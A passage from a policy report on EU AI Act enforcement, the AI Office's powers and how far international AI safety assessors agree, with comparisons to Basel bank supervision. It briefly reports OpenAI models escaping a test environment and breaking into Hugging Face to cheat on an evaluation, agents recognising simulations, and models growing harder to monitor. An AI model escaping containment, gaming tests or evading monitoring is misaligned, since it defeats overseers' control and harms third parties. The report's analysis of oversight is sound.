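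How promptly a country names its authorities is therefore a poor predictor of enforcement. Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia are among the nine countries that named both kinds of authority. All four also belong to the "dead letters" group in the research on labour directives, where rules existed on paper but often had little effect.

#### Telephone regulators and cybersecurity agencies

The Act lets each country choose what kind of body to put in charge. The Institute's table shows that countries strongly prefer telecommunications regulators.

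| Lead body | In place by June 2026 | Planned or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Communications or network regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Digital or AI agency | Denmark, Malta, Spain | Poland, Slovakia |
| Ministry | Hungary, Ireland | |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | |
| Consumer protection agency | | France, Latvia |
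| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |
| No clear choice | | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

These bodies' established habits may influence how they apply the Act. A communications regulator mostly deals with a few large companies it knows well, whereas a consumer agency is used to complaints from the public. Neither is likely to have much experience of discrimination in hiring, a weakness that labour inspectors in Central Europe shared. Some countries will reduce this problem by dividing the work among specialised bodies, as Ireland and Finland do.

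National enforcers may also have different incentives. Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, but a minister responsible for business growth has a reason to enforce the rules leniently against a promising local company. These differences have had little chance to affect outcomes, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

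Other public bodies can provide some of the missing expertise. All 27 countries have listed authorities that protect fundamental rights, from one in Hungary to 20 in Spain. These bodies can obtain the documents that companies must keep under the Act, but since the 2026 amendment they have to request them through the market surveillance authority. In a country that has not appointed one, an equality body investigating a hiring tool would have to rely on its powers under other laws.

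Staffing is harder to compare. Member states had to report the money and people available to their authorities, but the Commission's public list gives only the authorities' names. A country could meet the deadline by adding AI to an existing office's duties without hiring anyone.

### Later rules and missing standards

Regulation 2026/1744 gave the slower governments more time. The rules for hiring tools and other high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

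The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement mainly to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. Keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive and exposed companies to requirements that some countries had nobody to explain or enforce. But the governments that had missed their own deadline also approved the postponement in the Council, where they vote on EU laws. This weakens the incentive to meet the next deadline, although companies can now plan around fixed dates.

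A harmonised standard turns a broad legal requirement into technical steps. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its *Official Journal*, authorities must presume the provider meets the corresponding requirement. An official who disagrees must show why. Without standards, each authority works directly from the Act, and the Spanish company might have to run one set of bias tests for Dublin and another for Milan. The preamble mentions the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application".

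The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the delay in writing standards for high-risk AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development.

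This first standard covers AI providers' quality management systems. It should help authorities agree on whether a provider has suitable procedures, but it cannot show whether a particular hiring tool treats women fairly. PIP had an approved quality system while it was filling breast implants with the wrong gel. Standards on data, accuracy and risk management would do more to make authorities' decisions about the product itself consistent.

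The delay also affects certification. Under some EU product laws, manufacturers may assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, self-assessment is allowed only if standards or equivalent EU specifications also cover all the AI requirements. If those standards or specifications are still missing when the rules start in August 2028, more manufacturers will need a notified body, and there could be too few of them.

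Standards can't remove all the differences in the hiring example. They may specify how to measure bias, but officials will still choose which complaints to investigate and, as in the WhatsApp dispute, may disagree about how severely to punish a breach.

### The AI Office since August 2026

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. For the first year, though, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties.

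Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that following it creates no presumption of conformity. A developer can therefore follow the Code and still have to convince the AI Office that it has done enough. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models. The lack of standards matters less for consistency here than it does for hiring tools, because a single office applies the Code.

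The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the main ones. The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model and evaluate it, require changes, have it taken off the market and fine the developer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has also opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build products on another developer's model, and for whistleblowers.

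For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding. It will therefore face the same choice between negotiation and prohibition that divided national authorities over Booking.com's contracts, but its decision will apply throughout the EU. Some of the procedure is still unsettled, and in November the Commission was consulting on detailed rules for these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to the proposed rules.

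#### Thirty-six people and the first requests

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The previous month, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active.

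The first known enforcement steps have been requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can fine a company for refusing such a request.

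Critics want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter asking the EU to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want officials to be able to check the computing power and test results that developers report, since the strictest duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

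Four months is too short to judge the AI Office by its lack of fines. A request for information is a normal first step, and the evidence it produces may support a stronger decision later. Ireland's investigation of Instagram took more than three years to reach a draft decision. But the most advanced models change much faster than social networks did, so a similar delay could leave the AI Office ruling on a model that its developer has already replaced.

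#### Testing models before their release

Testing a dangerous model is most valuable before the public can use it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission has the power to test models at that stage, but a developer could dispute that power.

Parts of the Act support each position. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when documents are not enough to establish it, and does not expressly require the model to be on the market. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is still in development, so the AI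 Office must wait.

Harm can begin before a model is released. The models that attacked Hugging Face got out of a test environment, and developers often use new models internally before selling them. If the AI Office may evaluate only models already on the market, it will depend on developers' own reports until release. The Court of Justice would have the final say on whether the Office's powers are limited in this way.

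### One office or 27

The best argument for central enforcement is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere and few people know how to test one. If every member state built an evaluation unit as large as the AI Office's, the EU would need 972 specialists. Most would repeat one another's work, and small countries would struggle to compete with AI companies for staff. Under central enforcement, a developer would also have to answer only one set of questions instead of 27.

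Central enforcement also removes two causes of divergence found in the GDPR cases. The country that hosts a company's headquarters does not control the investigation, so it cannot slow it down to protect local jobs. Appeals go straight to the EU's own courts, so differences between national judges don't affect the result. Those courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The objection to a single office is that if the AI Office overlooks a dangerous fault, or decides not to act on it, no national authority can take over the case. Suppose the AI Office has a 20% chance of missing a fault, while a less skilled national authority has a 70% chance. If three national authorities examined the model independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 34% (0.7³), so the central office would be safer. With five authorities the chance would fall to 17%, and the national system would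 be slightly safer. Real examinations would be less independent, because officials would read the same company's documents and one another's conclusions, as in the Clearview cases. The calculation also assumes that all five authorities have enough staff to examine the model.

Uniform enforcement can also be weak in every country for political reasons. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the United States over trade and is seeking a global agreement on AI. A change of commissioner, like the one that preceded the charges against Google over its shopping results, could alter the Office's policy in all 27 countries at once.

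The 2026 amendment gives national authorities a limited way to press the AI Office. If they suspect that a system the Office supervises breaks the rules, they can send the Office a reasoned request, and it must reply within four months. The Office may decline to act but must explain why. This would make inaction more visible, at least to other regulators, although national authorities could not overrule the Office.

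The AI Office can also borrow investigators from national authorities and ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf. This could provide more people to apply a single interpretation of the Act. The regulation requires the Commission to provide adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. Until the budget funds a larger staff, the AI Office will depend partly on national specialists, and many member states have yet to build their own teams.

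## International AI safety standards and whether assessors agree

The AI Office can apply one reading of the AI Act throughout the EU, but no authority can do the same worldwide. An international AI safety standard would depend on assessors in many countries, each with its own staff, methods and government. Even if they all accepted it, two of them could examine the same model and reach different verdicts.

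Some evidence on whether assessors agree comes from government institutes that tested the same AI agents together, and from researchers who had three AI models judge the same responses against one written specification. Bank supervisors ran a similar exercise in 2013 and have been trying to reduce the disagreement they found since then.

### Testing the same agents in nine languages

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links public bodies that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes an early joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a later exercise on AI agents, which use tools such as email and file search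 to carry out tasks. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission. They wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank them. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so the lessons about method matter more than the scores.

One part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was large and closed, while model B was smaller and openly available. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting several messages from a file when one of them contained a password. People marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models, C and D, judged the same attempts.

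| Measure | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks model A passed | about 33% | about 57% |
| Tasks model B passed | about 14% | about 35% |
| Judge C disagreed with people | 15% | 36% |
| Judge D disagreed with people | 23% | 41% |

People and AI judges sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious. When a task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, people recognised it as malicious, but the AI judges classified it as harmless. They also disagreed about unfinished tasks. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

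The human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another too, including over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing names and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some also marked unclear cases as "not applicable" more readily than others. Each institute handled one to three languages, so differences between languages may partly reflect the institutes' labeling habits. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English labels, but the disagreement rates in the table compare people only with AI judges. To measure agreement between institutes, several of them would have to label the same attempts separately.

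Singapore and South Korea also tested agents for data leaks in common workplace tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's paper on the tests, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), suggests that people and automated judges can reach inconsistent results because they interpret a task and its context differently.

#### Settings that changed the scores

In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level puzzles) and Intercode (79 easier ones). Each model normally got ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the success rate.

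| Choice of method | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Largest effect: model E averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut model E's Intercode score by about 39%; little effect on model F |
| Limit on how much text the model may process | Little gain beyond one million tokens, or pieces of text |
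| Wording of the instructions | Averages fell by up to six points, but no significant effect overall |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect; the models usually found a way around it |

Temperature affected model E's hacking but not model F's. South Korea also varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant difference for model A. A standard that fixes only the settings that affected results in an earlier test could therefore miss settings that affect the next model.

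How testers count repeated attempts can matter even more. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and model F did the same with 45. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. An institute that reports the average will give it 30%. One that checks whether it succeeds at least once in ten attempts will have a 97% chance of recording a success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The ten-attempt measure is more useful for judging danger, since a hacker can keep trying, but the average is better for judging reliability.

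Testers also have to decide how to handle faulty tests. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. These problems did not necessarily cause the failures, but an institute that excluded the affected attempts would report higher scores than one that kept them, especially for model F.

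### Three AI judges and one specification

A common test protocol could settle most of these choices, but it would help less where the standard itself is open to interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem using OpenAI's published model specification, which sets out rules for how its models should behave. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the full specification, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response, and decided whether the response complied.

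The judges examined 5,000 responses. Claude flagged 48.1% of them as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses.

These percentages overstate the agreement, because judges who guessed would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

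A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On average, a judge flagged 40% of the responses, and two judges agreed on 72%. If two judges each flagged 40% at random, both would flag 16% of responses (0.4 × 0.4) and both would pass 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. Zhang and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

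In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted the response because the course contained no false statements, but Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. In another case, a user asked how a bank assesses loans and received a simplified example. Claude accepted the response as educational, while o3 faulted it for lacking a warning that it was not professional financial advice.

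Claude was a stricter judge than o3 overall, but this accounts for less than half of their disagreement. The two disagreed on 32.5% of responses. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged plus others, they would have disagreed on 12.6%, the difference between the rates at which they flagged responses. Most of the disagreement would remain if Claude were more lenient across the board, because the two judges also interpreted particular rules differently.

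Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force a choice between conflicting values, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. Newer models might also agree more. But the researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights, and they thought people could reasonably disagree about the same cases.

### Banks that rated the same borrowers

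The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international rules on how much capital banks need to absorb losses. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The rules let many large banks set the weights using their own models, which estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

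The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes how 32 large international banks rated a common set of governments, banks and companies. As the legal information service Better Regulation explains, using a common set largely removed differences in actual risk, so the remaining differences in the ratings were due to the banks' models and their supervisors' practices.

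Suppose three banks each have €10 million of capital and make the same €200 million of loans.

| Bank's view of the loans | Average risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 62.5% | €125 million | 8% |
| Typical | 50% | €100 million | 10% |
| Optimistic | 41.7% | €83 million | 12% |

The Committee found about this much spread at the extremes, where some banks' ratios could differ from a 10% benchmark by as much as two percentage points in either direction. Most banks were closer together. An investor who saw only the ratios would think the optimistic bank was much safer than the cautious one, even though they had the same capital and loans.

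The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. Similarly, in the AI exercise, model A did better than model B in every language, but the scores themselves varied widely. A safety standard usually needs the second, harder kind of judgment, because an authority must decide whether a model is safe enough, not just whether it is safer than another.

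The banks differed most over loans to governments, which seldom default and so provide little data, and least over loans to companies. Assessors of AI will also have little data on catastrophic risks, so they may disagree most about the dangers for which a common standard is most important.

#### A floor under the models

By November 2014 the Basel Committee had confirmed that banks' capital ratios differed for reasons other than risk, and it warned that this undermined confidence in the ratios (*Reports on measures to reduce risk-weighted asset variability*, 2014). It proposed to give banks fewer modelling choices and to limit how far their models could reduce risk weights (*Reducing excessive variability in banks' regulatory capital ratios*, 2014).

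The later version of this limit requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €130 million for the loans in the example, the floor is about €94 million. The optimistic bank must then use €94 million instead of €83 million, and its ratio falls from 12% to 10.6%. The cautious bank's ratio stays at 8%, so a smaller gap remains. The floor can also penalise a bank whose loans are safer than the formula assumes.

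The agreed remedy took years to become national law. According to the Basel Committee, the floor was in effect in around 85% of member jurisdictions by late 2025.

#### Peer reviews of national rules

The Basel Committee also set up peer reviews in 2012, and its *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) explains how they work. A country first assesses its own rules, and experts from other members compare them with the Basel standards line by line. A second expert checks each area. The team estimates how much each deviation affects banks' ratios, discusses its findings with the national authorities and proposes grades. A separate group reviews the draft, and the full Committee approves the published report. The process takes about a year.

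The reviews have led countries to change many national rules. Investment Executive reported that the first round found more than 1,000 deviations and that countries corrected most of them during the assessments. Countries have an incentive to do this because corrections made before a cut-off date count towards their grade. The reviewers have also criticised powerful members. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) gave the EU an overall grade of "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four, although it found eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules fully compliant.

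But the reviewers examine only the rules. Under the handbook, they are not to verify what banks do if the national rule is compliant, and they leave the quality of supervision to assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A country can therefore get the top grade even if its supervisors accept very optimistic models. The Basel Committee originally meant to review outcomes regularly as well, according to its *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). Its *RCAP Thematic assessments* states that such reviews of the revised rules must wait until countries have fully implemented them.

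ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50* reports that some members found the reviews too mechanical, but that the reviews also exposed ambiguities in the standards. The ABA Banking Journal, published by the American banking lobby, argues that stricter American capital requirements should make up for technical deviations elsewhere in the country's rules. Under the handbook, however, a stricter rule counts as compliant but can't compensate for a weaker one. The lobby has an interest in better grades for American rules, but its objection is reasonable if the aim is safe banks rather than similar texts.

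### What an AI management certificate covers

Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard that the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess risks and possible effects on people, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

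The organisation also decides which activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore make different decisions about release and both meet the standard, if they followed suitable procedures.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Auditors must understand AI and its risks, and certifiers must allow enough time for each audit and manage conflicts of interest. They visit at least once a year and repeat the full assessment every three years. These rules should make certifiers more competent and their methods more alike. But they don't require two certifiers to audit the same company separately and compare results, so routine audits don't show how often certifiers would disagree.

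Certification to either standard covers a company's procedures, as the approval of PIP's quality system did, and does not establish that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies from putting the certification mark on a product, because buyers might think the certifier had approved the product. The client also normally chooses and pays the certifier, so certification lacks the central payment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more honestly.

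### Ways to bring verdicts closer together

A standard can specify a precise test or impose a broad duty, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. A precise test leaves less to interpretation, especially if it fixes the settings, the number of attempts and how to handle faulty tasks. But assessors can still disagree about a system that is close to the pass mark. Suppose an agent must pass half of 156 tasks, and would pass 52% of all the tasks testers could choose. If two institutes each drew 156 tasks at random, they would reach different verdicts about 40% of the time by chance.

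Developers can also train a model to pass a fixed test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. In the joint exercise, some agents showed signs of knowing that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity as asked, then advised using such simulations responsibly. A broad duty lets assessors respond to new dangers and tricks, but the disagreements among the three AI judges suggest that assessors may interpret it differently. Standard-setters could fix the tests for measurable abilities and keep a broad duty for everything else.

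Shared reference cases would help with the broad part. Before assessing real models, every institute could receive the same model, test results and safety documents, and decide separately whether the model meets the standard. These cases would work like the banks' common set of borrowers. The results would show which institutes were unusually strict or lenient, and which sentences in the standard caused the most disagreement. Officials could then publish the agreed verdicts as guidance.

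Readers can also disagree about whether an example applies to a new case. In one example in OpenAI's specification, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. All five OpenAI models still refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues thought the tobacco example showed that the models should have written the essay, but another reader could fairly say that the cases differ because a business plan need not contain false claims about health.

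Peer review would work better for AI if reviewers looked at finished cases as well as national rules. A team of reviewers from three other countries could read a sample of an institute's files, including those closed without action, and note which cases they would have decided differently. Reviewers could give advice, as they do in banking, or have the power to change the result, as Europe's data protection authorities did with Ireland's draft fines. Institutes could also take turns testing successive versions of a model, just as American bank examiners take turns examining a bank, which would reveal consistent differences in strictness between institutes.

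The most far-reaching option is an international body with inspection powers, which could examine models and company records itself instead of relying on whatever evidence a national authority chose to collect. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and measure the material that countries have declared. AI inspectors could similarly check some quantities, such as the computing power used in training, but they would have to rely on judgment for many dangerous abilities. Because the body would be the only assessor, it would produce a single verdict, though that verdict could still be wrong. The body would also need the consent of the countries where the leading developers are based.

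### What the 2026 proposals contain

Several international proposals followed a series of AI incidents in 2026.

| Proposal | Main content | What it could do for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call (September) | Appeal by national leaders to keep the most advanced models under human control | Build support for common rules |
| Paris Call (November) | Tests for dangerous capabilities and shared warnings about serious incidents | Give assessors more of the same evidence |
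| UN call (November) | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Possibly create an international assessor |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board (under discussion) | A standing international body for AI safety | Possibly organise peer reviews and reference cases |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns that capable AI systems have got around testing safeguards. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by its publication. The call is an appeal, so it cannot itself create tests or appoint inspectors.

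The Paris Call is more specific. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Call's supporters promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings when something serious goes wrong. But the Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). Two signatories could therefore run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

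António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight could range from a panel that reads national reports to inspectors who can enter a laboratory, so its effect would depend on the powers governments agree to give it. Agreement will be hard to reach. In September the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI while 20 other countries called for stronger oversight at the UN, according to The Canadian Press's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

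Canada's proposed board did not yet exist in early December. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants countries to set something up very quickly. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises also asks them to support the board. The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation and runs peer reviews but cannot bind its members. If Canada's board followed that model, it could organise reviews and reference cases fairly soon, but it would have no power to inspect a developer that refused to cooperate.

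### Whether to tolerate divergence

Some divergence is useful. The institutes learned that temperature affected one model and not another because they deliberately tried different settings, which a single fixed protocol would not have allowed. Legal differences between countries also helped the Court of Justice decide that Booking.com did not need its price clauses, because the company had continued to do business in countries that had banned them.

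Local assessors may also judge local harm better. In the joint exercise, AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A central office that relied on AI judges tested mainly in English could miss dangers that a Kenyan or Indian assessor would recognise. Countries may also reasonably want different things from, for example, a tool that shares patients' data with doctors.

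Differences between assessors also protect against shared mistakes. If every institute used judge C, they would all tend to pass the same unsafe agents. The Basel Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, accepted in 2013 that some variation was to be expected when banks used their own models, though he thought the amount the committee had found needed attention. Forcing every bank to use one model would have made their ratios easier to compare, but an error in that model would have weakened all the banks at once.

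These arguments are strongest when the harm stays in the country that made the decision. If Italy is too lenient with a hiring tool, the victims will mostly be job applicants in Italy, and Italian voters can demand stricter enforcement. But a powerful general-purpose model can cause harm far from the authority that approved it. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that such incidents are often international and likely to happen again. If a developer lets anyone download a model, a stricter country can't recall the copies. The most lenient assessor may then determine the risk for everyone, and other countries may learn from its mistake only after it has harmed them.

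Countries could keep their own methods and still agree that a serious finding by one obliges the others to investigate. This would preserve the benefit of independent checks, but it would also produce more false alarms. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of the three AI judges flagged all five models' responses 9.7% of the time. When a flag from any one judge was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%. Letting any one country stop a release could have a similar effect, so it would be safer for one country's finding to pause a release briefly while the others examine the evidence.
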